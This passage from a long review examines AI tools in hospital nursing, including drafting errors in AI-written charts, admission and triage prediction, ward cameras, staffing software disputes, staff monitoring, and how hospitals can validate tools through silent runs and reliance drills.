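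A larger experiment took place in three Taiwanese hospitals, which began using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024 to draft each patient's nursing handover document from the chart. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, estimate that nurses finished each document 63 seconds faster. The raw averages fell by about two minutes, from roughly four to two, and adjusting for hospital and shift seems unlikely to halve the difference. The baseline was a single month. The hospitals also reorganised the form when they introduced the AI drafts, and the new form may have saved time by itself.

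During testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The team instructed the model not to add new values and required nurses to check every draft, but judged the remaining risk unacceptable. It stopped using the model for vital signs and now displays the recorded readings directly. That seems the right decision, since copying numbers between screens does not require a language model.

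*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* examined AI summaries of doctors' calls about transferring heart-attack patients. Several times, a summary recorded a drug as given when a doctor had said only that it was ready or under consideration. A nurse relying on that summary could withhold the drug, thinking the patient had already received it. In 2 of 31 summaries, events were in the wrong order.

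Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026) studied hedged language in 203 simulated handovers in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored an F1 of 0.85 for detecting which topics the nurses had covered, but only 0.41 for picking out uncertain remarks such as "I think ENT reviewed him". The second score is low partly because the two experienced nurses who marked the transcripts hardly agreed on what counted as uncertain. The model scored 0.84 when the speaker plainly said that something was unknown. An AI draft is therefore more likely to include a nurse's doubt if the nurse says "I don't know if he has signed the consent form" than if the nurse says he should be fine.

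### Four kinds of error

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Breslin, a nurse at Sparrow hospital, told the union National Nurses United (2024) that he could have given a patient a harmful dose because the automated handoff left out information a colleague had documented elsewhere in the chart. He caught the omission because he knew which drugs are normally given for the patient's condition and went looking. The handoff may not have involved generative AI, but AI summaries can leave out information in the same way.

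*Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* describes a tool from Singapore that leaves a visible marker in its draft wherever a safety-critical item is missing, so the supervisor has to address the gap before submitting the report. A similar marker would help with flowsheets, as long as the missing item is on the tool's list of items to check.

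| Error | Example | A way to catch it | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | An average temperature that nobody recorded | Show the source reading or the nurse's spoken words beside each entry | Words that the software misheard |
| Omission | A handoff that leaves out a drug given earlier | Mark required items that are still empty | Anything not on the required list |
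| Wrong patient or row | A mother's headache in her child's chart, or a foot pulse recorded as every pulse | Scan the wristband before recording, and leave a row empty if the nurse did not specify it | A relative's words in the right room, or a scan of a spare label |
| Copied-forward normal | "Skin intact" carried over from the last shift when nobody has turned the patient | Accept only findings that someone has spoken or typed this shift | A nurse who repeats the old finding without looking |

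The headache and intact skin examples are hypothetical, and no study here has tested the remedies suggested in the last two rows. Copying forward predates AI, and ambient tools may reduce it. In 14 emergency departments, clinicians' notes contained less copied text after the departments introduced ambient AI (*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*). In a flowsheet, the danger is that the software itself fills in a normal value, as it did with the pulses at Mercy.

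### Does checking use up the time saved?

Wells and Park describe a hypothetical nurse who spends much of her shift looking for errors in AI summaries and suggesting corrections. Studies so far haven't found that much checking. In the German study, nurses spent about two more minutes per shift reviewing entries and looking things up, but saved nearly 17 minutes on everything else. The observers may have counted some checking as dictation, but the total time still fell.

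In Taiwan, nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month, and still finished sooner. Chen and colleagues also report how long the AI took to write each draft and how long the nurse took to review it, but the writing time is almost exactly 15% of the review time in every hospital, shift and month. Real timings would vary more, so the split looks like a calculation from a fixed ratio, and only the total time is useful.

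These results show that nurses' current checking takes less time than the drafts save, but not that nurses are checking enough. A nurse who files 300 entries by voice and takes three seconds to confirm each one would spend 15 minutes checking, as much time as the German nurses saved. At Mercy, nurses finished an end-of-shift note in 32 seconds on average, which is enough time to read the draft but not to compare it with the chart it came from. They have to rely on their memory of the shift, which may be good enough for their own patients on a quiet night.

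We can't settle this from the share of drafts that nurses edit, either. At one of the Taiwanese hospitals, that share fell from 80% to 60% on night shifts between October and November. The drafts may have improved, or nurses may have begun to trust them. The edit counts may also be unreliable, since another hospital's number of edited drafts is the same in both months on all three shifts, which is almost certainly a mistake.

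A hospital could ask nurses to check only the entries that are abnormal or have changed since the last shift. This would save time and catch a fever that the AI made up. But it would miss a pulse that the AI recorded as normal when no nurse had felt for it, because that entry would look the same as a real normal finding.

### What happens to models that learn from nurses' charting?

Other software also reads the chart. CONCERN, for example, uses the frequency and timing of a nurse's entries to infer that she is worried. No study seems to have measured how AI-drafted charting affects such models, so the effects described here are inferences.

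Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses usually record four sets of observations overnight for a stable patient and eight for one who worries them. If voice charting makes recording so easy that the stable patient now gets seven, a model trained on the old records to link frequent charting with risk may raise his rating to yellow. Software that fills in rows automatically would add entries that don't reflect any nurse's attention. A worried nurse's extra entries would then stand out less, and the model might miss a patient who is deteriorating.

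If a nurse records three visits and files them together at five in the morning, the software might give all three entries the filing time, or give each the time she spoke. The filing time would hide the pattern CONCERN looks for, whereas the time she spoke could improve on current practice by removing the delays that come with busy shifts.

Rossetti (2026), a named inventor on CONCERN's patent application, warns developers in *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* not to assume that nursing data stay consistent over time or that the same information will always be in the same fields. In her hypothetical example of software misreading a gap in the chart, a patient's lunch is late, so the nurse holds back his insulin and gives him crackers. An AI agent designed to shorten hospital stays detects only that a dose is overdue and recommends that a doctor give it. The doctor does, and the patient's blood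 sugar falls to a critical level.

Ambient documentation could help here. If a nurse says aloud that she is holding the insulin until lunch arrives, the system can record a reason she might never have typed. But the other software can use that reason only if it is in a field the software reads, and a flowsheet may have no row for it.

Errors can also spread from one tool to the next. Goettl described sepsis software that reads nurses' free text together with the vital signs. If a drafting tool enters a normal temperature that nobody took, a risk score that uses it may come out low. The nurse may then treat the temperature and the score as two separate reasons not to worry, when both come from the same mistake.

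A hospital that introduces ambient documentation one unit at a time, as in Wisconsin, could check whether this affects its warning scores. It would compare the share of patients flagged on each unit before and after the change, and the share of flagged patients who went on to deteriorate. If the share flagged changed but patients were about as sick as before, the score would need retraining on the new kind of chart.

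## How well does AI triage patients, monitor them and set staffing?

Besides calculating warning scores, hospitals use nurses' entries in software that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed or works out how many nurses a ward should have.

### Who will need a bed?

In an emergency department, a triage nurse takes each new patient's vital signs, asks what is wrong and decides how long the patient can safely wait. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, asked triage nurses at six Mount Sinai Health System hospitals in New York to also predict whether patients would be admitted. In September and October 2024, 574 nurses made yes-or-no predictions for 46,912 visits. The researchers compared these with the predictions of a machine-learning model trained on about 1.8 million earlier visits.

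The nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted in 81.6% of cases, and they identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted. The model was right in 85.4% of cases and identified 70.8%. Because the hospitals admitted only about one patient in five, always predicting "no" would have been right about 80% of the time. Counts per 1,000 patients, calculated from the published rates, show the difference more clearly.

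| Outcome and prediction | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, as predicted | 127 | 139 |
| Admitted, but not predicted | 69 | 57 |
| Sent home, but predicted to be admitted | 115 | 90 |
| Sent home, as predicted | 689 | 714 |

The researchers then counted the nurse's answer as a vote alongside the model's. For this test, they treated a probability above 50% from the model as a prediction of admission, instead of the 30% used in the first comparison. The model was right 86.7% of the time alone and 86.2% of the time with the nurse's vote.

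The nurses' judgement still contributed to the model's predictions, because the model already used their notes and the urgency level they had assigned. That level was one of its three strongest predictors, along with age and medical history. A yes-or-no vote also leaves out how sure the nurse was. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a scoring tool beat nurses overall, but nurses did better than the tool when they were confident.

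The team did not put the model into live use, so the study cannot show whether patients would have reached a ward sooner. A summary for doctors, epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025), suggests that such tools could reduce overcrowding, but the team did not measure this.

### Why admission is not the same as urgency

Mount Sinai's triage nurses use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* notes that the index is mainly for deciding who gets care first, not for predicting who will be admitted. Mount Sinai's hospitals admitted 64.8% of patients at level 1, 38.6% at level 2, 16.0% at level 3, and fewer than 2% at levels 4 and 5.

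More than a third of the most urgent patients were therefore not admitted. A woman with a severe allergic reaction may need adrenaline within minutes and still go home the same day. An elderly man with an infected leg may be almost certain to need admission but can probably wait an hour. A model trained to predict admission could rank him above her, which would be dangerous if the hospital used the ranking to decide whom to treat first.

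Admission predictions are more useful for finding beds. Nover and colleagues cite research in which 17.4% of intensive care patients died when their transfer from the emergency department was delayed, compared with 12.9% of those transferred without delay, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. To plan ahead, a hospital mainly needs to know how many patients will be admitted, rather than which ones. If 20 patients each have a 30% chance of admission, it should expect to need about six beds.

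Reserving a bed for a particular patient is riskier, because at the 30% threshold about four in ten of the patients the model predicted would be admitted went home. Nover and colleagues warn that a hospital could hold beds for such patients while patients already admitted waited in the emergency department.

### When software underestimates an emergency

Other software suggests the urgency level itself. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* (Aqtam, Shouli and Alkorom, 2026) reports that in Canadian and Australian studies the software's ratings matched those of expert nurses in 76% to 92% of cases. In a Chinese emergency department, average triage time fell by 23%. The review also describes Lebanese research in which the software needed extensive adaptation to local diseases, language and ways of describing illness.

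Agreement with expert ratings is a poor measure of safety because most patients are not emergencies. If eight patients in 100 needed treatment at once, software that rated all 100 as able to wait would match an expert's ratings for the other 92 but miss every emergency. The under-triage rate, the share of urgent patients whom the tool puts in a less urgent category, is more useful. Over-triage, the opposite error, takes staff away from other patients.

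Language models have done well at comparing how urgently patients need care. In a 2024 study at the University of California, San Francisco, GPT-4 read clinical notes on 10,000 pairs of emergency patients and picked the more urgent patient in 89% of pairs. On a sample of 500 pairs, it scored 88% and a doctor scored 86%. But a model can rank two patients correctly and still rate both as less urgent than they are.

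In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public, 60 written cases in varying versions. It under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), for example, it advised patients to get checked within a day or two. It recognised typical strokes and severe allergic reactions. The service advises people at home, and newer models may do better, so the 52% is not an estimate for a hospital triage desk. The results do suggest that hospitals testing AI triage should start with emergencies that don't look like textbook ones.

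### Cameras in psychiatric bedrooms

On a ward, cameras and sensors can monitor patients between nurses' visits. Some systems warn staff when a patient at risk of falling starts to get out of bed. Others estimate breathing and pulse without touching the patient. Oxevision, from the British company Oxehealth, does this in psychiatric wards, mainly in England. An infrared-sensitive camera in the bedroom picks up small chest movements and slight changes in skin colour, which software uses to estimate breathing and pulse rates. It can also alert staff when a patient has left the bed or spent a long time in the bathroom. Wells and Park chose Oxevision as one of three tools to examine in depth.

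On these wards, staff check some patients several times an hour through the night, and opening the door or shining a torch can wake them. A camera lets staff check that a patient is breathing without waking him. Studies by hospitals working with the company have reported fewer falls at night and less self-harm in bedrooms. These were mostly small before-and-after comparisons, so changes in patients or staffing could explain part of the improvement. A 2024 systematic review in *BMC Medicine* found too little evidence to conclude that surveillance technology on mental health wards made patients safer. Many of the studies it covered had authors with conflicts of interest.

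Campaigners, including former patients of these wards, object mainly to how hospitals obtain consent. Many psychiatric patients are in hospital under a legal order, and they may not feel free to refuse a camera or even know that it is on. Cameras could also make things worse for patients whose illness convinces them that people are watching them.

The other objection is that staff will use the camera instead of going into the room. A normal pulse does not show whether a patient is frightened or planning to hurt himself, and a nurse might find out by talking to him. Oxehealth presents the system as an addition to in-person checks, but an understaffed ward has an obvious reason to rely more on the camera. The risk would then be greatest where patients most need a conversation.

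NHS England has neither required hospitals to use such cameras nor banned them. In its February 2025 principles for digital technology on mental health wards, it leaves the decision to each hospital trust and asks trusts to consider consent, privacy and patients' rights.

### Nurses on a screen and AI that talks to patients

Nurses can also monitor patients remotely by camera. Muir and colleagues analysed survey responses from 880 US hospital nurses who worked alongside these virtual nurses. According to HealthDay's *Virtual nursing programs may not offload in hospital nurses* (2025), 53% named patient observation as a main use, 45% admission and discharge work, and 37% patient education. But 57% said virtual nurses did not reduce their workload, and a tenth of that group said their workload had grown.

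More than half of the nurses nevertheless thought that virtual nurses improved care, though only 11% of that group called the improvement substantial, according to the American Organization for Nursing Leadership's *Study: Front-line nurses have mixed views on virtual nursing*. Both views can be right. A remote nurse may spot a patient climbing out of bed whom nobody on the ward has noticed, but a ward nurse still has to go to him.

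Some hospitals are also trying AI agents that talk to patients without a nurse. The agents can phone patients before or after treatment, or explain instructions on a screen. Associated Press' *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* describes Xoltar, a company working with the Mayo Clinic on an assistant to teach people ways of coping with chronic pain. Xoltar is also developing an avatar to help smokers quit. In early tests, patients talked to the program for about 14 minutes, which suggests they were willing to use it but doesn't show whether it eased their pain or helped them stop smoking.

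Roschelle Fritz, of the nursing school at the University of California, Davis, told the Associated Press that very sick people account for most health care in the US, and questioned whether chatbots suit them. In Wells and Park's fictional night shift, for example, an AI nurse on a screen gives an older man his discharge instructions but can't understand his accent, and he can't work out how to follow up with his specialists. A human nurse can ask a patient to repeat the instructions in his own words and notice if he has misunderstood. An AI agent could ask the same question, but a hospital would need to test whether it recognised a wrong answer, especially from patients who are confused or have a strong accent.

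### Does predicting falls and pressure injuries prevent them?

Hospitals often use cameras and virtual nurses to prevent falls. Henry Ford Health, in Michigan, tried virtual nursing for eight months at its Jackson hospital, with a warning system that detects potential falls. In the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025), the health system's Wallis reported that stays on the virtual units were 10.2% shorter and that overtime and staff turnover were lower. These are the hospital's own early results, and they don't include the number of falls.

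Shorr and colleagues measured falls in a randomised trial of simpler bed alarms, which covered 16 units of an American hospital and nearly 28,000 patients. Staff on half of the units received training and support to use the alarms more. They used them far more than staff on the other units, but their patients did not fall significantly less often. By the time an alarm goes off, the patient is already moving, and the nurse may be several rooms away.

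Fall TIPS did better. The nurse and patient review the patient's risks together and match each one to a precaution, such as help with walking to the toilet for someone who is unsteady. Dykes and colleagues (2020) found that after three American academic medical centres introduced it, falls dropped by 15% and falls with injury by 34%. The study was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed. Fall TIPS uses a standard point score, so the gain probably came from how nurses acted on the risks rather than from better prediction.

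There is less evidence on pressure injuries. A 2019 Cochrane review found only two trials of whether risk scores prevent them, and neither gave good evidence that scores work better than a nurse's own judgement. In the larger trial, an Australian hospital randomly assigned 1,231 patients to one of two scores or to judgement alone, and between 5% and 8% of patients in each group developed an injury. Machine learning may well predict pressure injuries more accurately than those scores, but *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management* (Darach, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports no randomised trial of whether it prevents them. Its 21 studies include one of a Korean machine-learning tool for pressure-injury risk and one of the factors that matter in preventing falls, but the only randomised trial tested software for managing pain.

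Acting on a prediction also takes staff time. Suppose a tool flags ten patients on a ward who each need turning every two hours, and each turn takes two people five minutes. That is 120 turns a day, or 20 hours of staff time. If the ward has no spare staff, a more accurate list of patients at risk may change little.

### How many nurses is enough?

The number of nurses on a ward also affects how many patients survive. In a 2002 study of 168 Pennsylvania hospitals, Aiken and colleagues found that each extra surgical patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death within 30 days. At that rate, the odds of death were 31% higher when nurses had eight patients each than when they had four.

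Hospitals with more nurses may also be better in other ways, so a comparison within one hospital is useful. Needleman and colleagues (2011) followed almost 198,000 admissions to a large American hospital. A patient's risk of death rose by about 2% for each shift in which their unit was at least eight nursing hours below its target. The study was observational, but differences between hospitals are a less likely explanation for this result.

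Software increasingly helps to set staffing levels. In the research that *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management* reviews, machine learning most often forecasts how many staff a ward will need, and optimisation programs then build the rota. These programs look for the best fit between the forecast, the available nurses, the rules on hours and the shifts that nurses have requested. Managers have to decide how much a refused request counts against the cost of overtime or an agency nurse, and nurses may blame the software for a rota that mostly reflects that decision.

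### The Timpani dispute

HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, developed its scheduling tool, Timpani, with the software company Palantir. HCA has introduced the tool at about 130 of its 190 locations since 2023, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *Wired*.

Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a union leader, told *Wired* that she had asked for 50 specific 12-hour shifts over four months and that the software gave her a different one more than half the time. She and five nurses elsewhere made similar complaints, including that Timpani schedules too few nurses, or too few experienced ones, particularly on Sundays. Retzloff described shifts when all four of her colleagues were junior, so she had to delay care for the sickest patients while she guided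 the others through milder cases. According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), nurses interviewed for Wells and Park's study said the scheduling program had made them work six shifts in a row.

Nurses from HCA hospitals who planned to protest in Tampa on 2 December believe the purpose of the company's scheduling software is to cut staff, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026). HCA says that its nursing leaders, not the software, make the final scheduling decisions. But a manager with 60 nurses to schedule may approve most of a proposed rota unchanged, and automation bias would make that more likely. Her control over staffing also depends on whether she can add a nurse when the software calculates that the ward has enough.

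The nurses' accounts are specific, but they come from a few people, several of them probably active in a union that opposes the tool. They are evidence that a shift with four junior nurses happened, but not that Timpani made such shifts more common. HCA should have the data to test that. It introduced the tool at different hospitals at different times, and about 60 locations still don't use it, so researchers could compare nurses per patient, the share of experienced staff and the number of refused requests before and after each hospital switched. They could also count how often managers changed the proposed rota. A low count could mean either that the rotas were good or that managers didn't check them, so researchers would need to consider it alongside the staffing figures.

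### When the staffing score depends on the chart

Some hospitals also use software to estimate patients' acuity, meaning how much nursing each patient needs. The union National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 nurses between January and March 2024. Half said their employer calculated acuity from EHR data, and 69% of those said the result differed from their own assessment, according to Advisory Board (2024). The respondents were nurses and union members, who may be more critical than most, and a difference alone does not show whether the nurse or the software was right.

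The software may underestimate how many nurses a ward needs because it can use only what nurses have already charted, and nurses chart late when they are busy. For example, if a patient gets worse at two in the afternoon and his nurse spends the next two hours at his bedside, his chart may still show him as stable when the software sets the evening's staffing at three o'clock. The ward may then get one nurse fewer than it needs, and the evening nurses fall behind on their own charting. A hospital could check for this by recalculating old acuity scores from the complete charts and comparing them with the scores it used at the time.

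Good evidence on whether staffing software helps nurses will take years. BiotechHunter's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nurse Staffing Study* describes a planned study of 660 participants, due to finish in March 2029, that will test whether a generative AI tool can distribute work better among nurses and nursing assistants. The condition under study is burnout, and the study is probably too small to show any effect on patients' deaths.

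The number of nurses also matters for the other tools. *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, a paper from November 2026, argues that somebody must have the time and authority to oversee AI, so staffing affects safety as well as capacity. Its opponents can point out that every health technology so far has added to nurses' work, so fixed limits on patients per nurse may work well for another 20 years. Either way, if a hospital cuts nurses because software monitors patients, it has fewer people to notice the software's errors.

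### Watching the nurses

The same systems can also monitor staff. In a September 2026 survey, 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking (Diaz, 2026, *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched*). The figure reflects what staff have noticed and may understate how much data hospitals hold. Any EHR that logs clicks and times, like those in St Louis and at NYU Langone, can show when a nurse opened a chart and how long she spent in it, whether or not she thinks of this as tracking.

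Clean hands prevent infections, so hospitals can have a good reason to monitor whether staff clean theirs, using video, location signals or wearable sensors. But *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings* reports that some systems were less accurate when the camera angle changed or something blocked the view, and that few studies checked whether accuracy differed between groups of staff. A nurse whose ward has a badly placed camera could get a poor hygiene score even though she washed her hands. Counting missed handwashing by ward instead of by person would do less harm to individuals when the system is wrong, and would still show where to put another dispenser.

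Time limits on calls can discourage nurses from asking enough questions. A patient who describes a heart attack as indigestion, for example, may need several more questions before a nurse realises what is wrong. In The Markup's *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), seven current and former nurses who answer advice and triage calls for Kaiser Permanente said managers routinely criticised nurses who spent more than 15 minutes on a call. Seven accounts are too few to show how common this is across the company. Kaiser could check for harm by comparing short and long calls about similar symptoms and counting how many callers later needed emergency care.

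## How should a hospital introduce a tool and check that it stays safe?

By 2025, 81% of US hospitals used AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Seventy per cent used it to predict inpatients' risks, and a third used it to summarise charts for nursing handoffs. Most relied at least partly on outside companies' tools, so they had to check whether software built on data from other hospitals' patients would be safe on their own wards.

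The Coalition for Health AI's draft *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) has four checkpoints: after planning, before a small pilot, before full use, and at intervals for as long as the tool is in use. The table divides the same process into ten steps.

| Step | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the problem | Would software fix it? | Where care failed in recent cases |
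| 2. Choose a tool | Which one, if any? | Results on similar patients, against a simple score |
| 3. Validate locally | Does it work on this hospital's patients? | Accuracy on the hospital's own past records |
| 4. Silent run | Does it work on live data? | Missed cases, false alerts and how early the warnings come |
| 5. Simulate with nurses | Do nurses catch its errors? | Their judgements with and without the tool |
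| 6. Set the threshold | How many warnings can staff answer? | Alert counts from the silent run |
| 7. Train | Are staff ready? | Performance on practice cases |
| 8. Start on a few units | Does care change? | Comparison with units that are still waiting |
| 9. Monitor | Does it still work? | Monthly figures and chart reviews |
| 10. Withdraw | Should it go? | A stopping rule written before step 8 |

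### Defining the problem and choosing a tool

To define the problem, a nurse and a doctor could read the charts of the hospital's last 30 unplanned transfers to intensive care. For each patient, they would note when the first sign of trouble appeared, when somebody called for help and when help came. If nobody noticed the signs, an early warning might be useful. If nurses called and no doctor came, as often happened at the Mayo Clinic, a better score would mostly flag patients the nurses had already identified. The hospital should then work on the response instead.

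Developers define deterioration differently, which makes their products difficult to compare. Of the 12 AI systems that van der Vegt and colleagues studied, 11 counted death in hospital as deterioration, nine counted unplanned transfer to intensive care and four counted cardiac arrest. Two vendors that both claim 80% sensitivity may therefore be referring to different events. The number of inputs also varied, from 4 to 111.

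A hospital buying a tool should ask which events its accuracy figure covers, which patients the developer left out, and how much better the tool does than a point score such as the National Early Warning Score. Van der Vegt and colleagues argue that an AI system has to be accurate enough to justify its extra cost and complexity. The Coalition for Health AI suggests that hospitals require vendors, as a condition of purchase, to supply the evidence needed for the coalition's pre-pilot checkpoint.

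### Testing on local patients

*Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most failures of predictive performance in health care AI to differences between the patients a tool was tested on and the patients it is used on. A hospital can quickly look for such differences by running the tool on its past records, but old records can make a tool look better than it is. If a nurse takes a blood pressure at three and enters it at five, the finished chart may show it at three, although software calculating a score at four would not have had it. A silent run avoids this problem because it uses only the data available at the time.

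*The silent trial* describes one such trial that caught a serious failure. A model for predicting whether a blockage was causing swelling in an infant's kidney had an AUC of 0.90 in earlier testing but only 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of patients. A changed image format is easy to overlook in planning, and a ward that skipped the silent trial would have been using a useless score.

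Hospitals can also use the results of a silent run to make later decisions. An NHS team that tested a chest X-ray tool this way used the findings to choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe for its intended use (*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*). *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that no formal guidance exists for silent testing in health care. Hospitals have to decide for themselves how long a silent run should last.

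### How long should a silent run last?

Suppose a hospital expects an early warning system to have about 80% sensitivity and wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points either way. Sensitivity concerns only patients who deteriorate, so the hospital has to wait for enough of them. The usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *n* is the number of deteriorations, *p* is the expected sensitivity, *d* is the margin of error and 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. Here that is 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01, or about 62 deteriorations. If patients deteriorate on 2% of patient-days, the hospital needs 3,100 patient-days, which takes about 103 days on a full 30-bed ward. Halving the margin to five points would take four times as long.

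If the tool also has 90% specificity, it will by then have flagged about 50 of the 62 deteriorations and raised about 304 false alerts, so about 14% of its alerts will have been correct. The hospital can estimate the share of correct alerts much sooner than the sensitivity because it has far more alerts than deteriorations to count. After one month, it would know that share to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to judge how often the tool will interrupt nurses unnecessarily. It would know the sensitivity only to within about 18 points, which is too imprecise to judge how many patients the tool will miss.

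The 2% figure is also optimistic, because Van der Vegt and colleagues put deterioration at about 2% of admissions rather than of patient-days. If each patient stays five days, that is only about 0.4% of patient-days, and one ward would need about 17 months to reach 62 cases. Five such wards together would need the same 103 days.

For each correct warning, the hospital should also record how long it came before staff acted, since Epic's first sepsis model looked accurate partly because its inputs reflected doctors' own suspicions. Some alerts that look false will be for patients whom nurses noticed and treated in time without the tool, so reviewers need to read a sample of the charts as well as count outcomes.

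### What can a small hospital do?

A hospital with 15 occupied beds and deterioration on 0.4% of patient-days would wait almost three years for 62 cases. It could pool its results with those of other hospitals that run the same version of the tool. But a good pooled result can hide a fault at one site, such as a blood pressure row that feeds the wrong field, so each hospital should also compare the tool's inputs with the charts of perhaps 50 patients.

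A small hospital could also run the tool on the records of every patient who deteriorated in the past few years, along with a random sample of stable patients. The hospital then gets more cases without the wait, but the problem of late entries returns. If the system records when each entry was made as well as the time the nurse gave for it, the hospital can hide late entries from the tool.

A hospital can detect a very poor tool with as few as 20 deteriorations. A tool with 80% sensitivity would flag about 16 of them, and would flag 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time. A tool with 50% sensitivity would flag 12 or fewer about 87% of the time. A hospital whose tool flags 12 or fewer therefore has good reason to stop, though a higher count would not prove that the tool reaches 80%. If a hospital cannot collect even 20 cases, a simple point score with a clear rule for calling help may be the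 better purchase.

### Two accounts of why adoption succeeds or fails

A tool that passes these tests can still fail if nurses ignore it or use it badly. In the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989, people are more likely to intend to use a system, and then to use it, if they think it is useful and easy to use. A hospital can measure both opinions with a short questionnaire after a demonstration, which helps to explain the model's popularity.

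However, the model is little help in judging whether using the tool is a good idea. The red bar in the Ohio State experiment was easy to read but sometimes misled people. Nurses also often have to use a system. Those who copied wristband barcodes were still using the scanner, so a usage figure would have included them as successes.

Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh's 2010 sociotechnical model divides the whole setting in which a tool is used into eight interacting parts: hardware and software, clinical content, screens, people, workflow and communication, the hospital's policies and culture, outside rules, and monitoring of the system itself. Barcode scanning had problems with several of these at once, including hardware, screens and workflow.

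*Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* (Borycki, Peute and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar idea, the technology-induced error, which can arise from a system's design or from how the system fits the work around it. Ordinary software tests often miss these errors because the errors appear only under real conditions, such as an emergency. The sociotechnical model's weakness is that almost any failure fits one of its eight parts. It gives a hospital a good list of things to inspect but doesn't predict which will go wrong or which to fix first.

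### Nurses' part in design

Both accounts are reasons to involve nurses before the hospital buys a tool, because nurses can judge whether it would be useful and know the work it has to fit. Brad Goettl of the American Nurses Enterprise told Hagland that some AI companies employ physicians but no nurses. He wants projects to include an informatics nurse, who can explain how an alert travels through the EHR, and a triage nurse, who knows what happens when it arrives in the middle of an assessment.

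There is little evidence about how much nurses now contribute to choosing a tool's inputs. None of the developers in van der Vegt and colleagues' review explained how they chose their initial list or whether they had asked clinicians, though they may have asked and not reported it. Nurses would probably improve the choice, since they know which readings staff take late or copy forward, but no study here compares tools built with and without their help.

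### Testing nurses and the tool together

A silent run tests only the software. To find out whether nurses catch its errors, a hospital has to show them some wrong outputs, as the Ohio State researchers did. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this routinely, and compares it to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff to see who clicks.

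In a reliance drill, the organisers choose an error that matters but is not obvious, assess what could go wrong if somebody acts on it, run the drill, check afterwards for harm, and help people who accepted the error. In Hunter and colleagues' example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and the software plants a medical mistake in about one email in 1,000. The software blocks sending during the drill, so the mistake never reaches a patient.

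At that rate, a doctor who sends 30 drafts a day would meet a planted error about once every seven weeks. The rarity makes the test realistic, but learning much about any one doctor would take years. A simulation with more errors can give results faster, though people who meet several will become suspicious and may check more carefully than they do at work.

For an early warning score, a hospital might ask 20 nurses to judge 20 past cases each, three of which show a wrong score. At least one of the wrong scores should be too low, because a false reassurance is harder to notice than a false alarm. With 60 judgements on wrong scores, the hospital could estimate the share of errors that nurses catch, to within about 13 percentage points at best.

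The nurses, or a similar group, also have to judge the planted-error cases without the tool. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A nurse who accepts a wrong low score might have missed the deterioration anyway, so the hospital needs the unaided results to tell how much of the error the tool caused.

When a hospital plants errors to test whether nurses catch them, the errors should look as convincing as the tool's real output. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered cases with and without help from a language model. When physicians had the right answer and the model then gave wrong advice, they kept their answer 92% of the time if the advice had no citation and 35% of the time if it had one. A hospital that tests nurses only on wrong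 answers without citations could greatly overestimate their ability to catch errors in polished drafts that cite sources.

### Costs and objections

The most serious objection is that a drill on live patients could hurt someone. Hunter and colleagues suggest timing drills to avoid emergencies or letting doctors suspend them. Where the danger is too high, they would keep drills out of live work. For nurses' charts, a training room is much safer, because a false temperature planted in a real flowsheet could reach a doctor or a sepsis score before anyone removed it.

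Drills can also make staff anxious, because any output might be a planted error. Staff may become too sceptical and reject correct advice, or turn to chatbots that the hospital doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose to staff after each drill and monitoring morale. They would first warn people who miss an error, then send those who keep missing errors on a course. But if most nurses miss the same error, the display or the workload is more likely to be the cause than carelessness. Reporting results by unit, as with missed handwashing, would make it easier for nurses to say why they missed an error.

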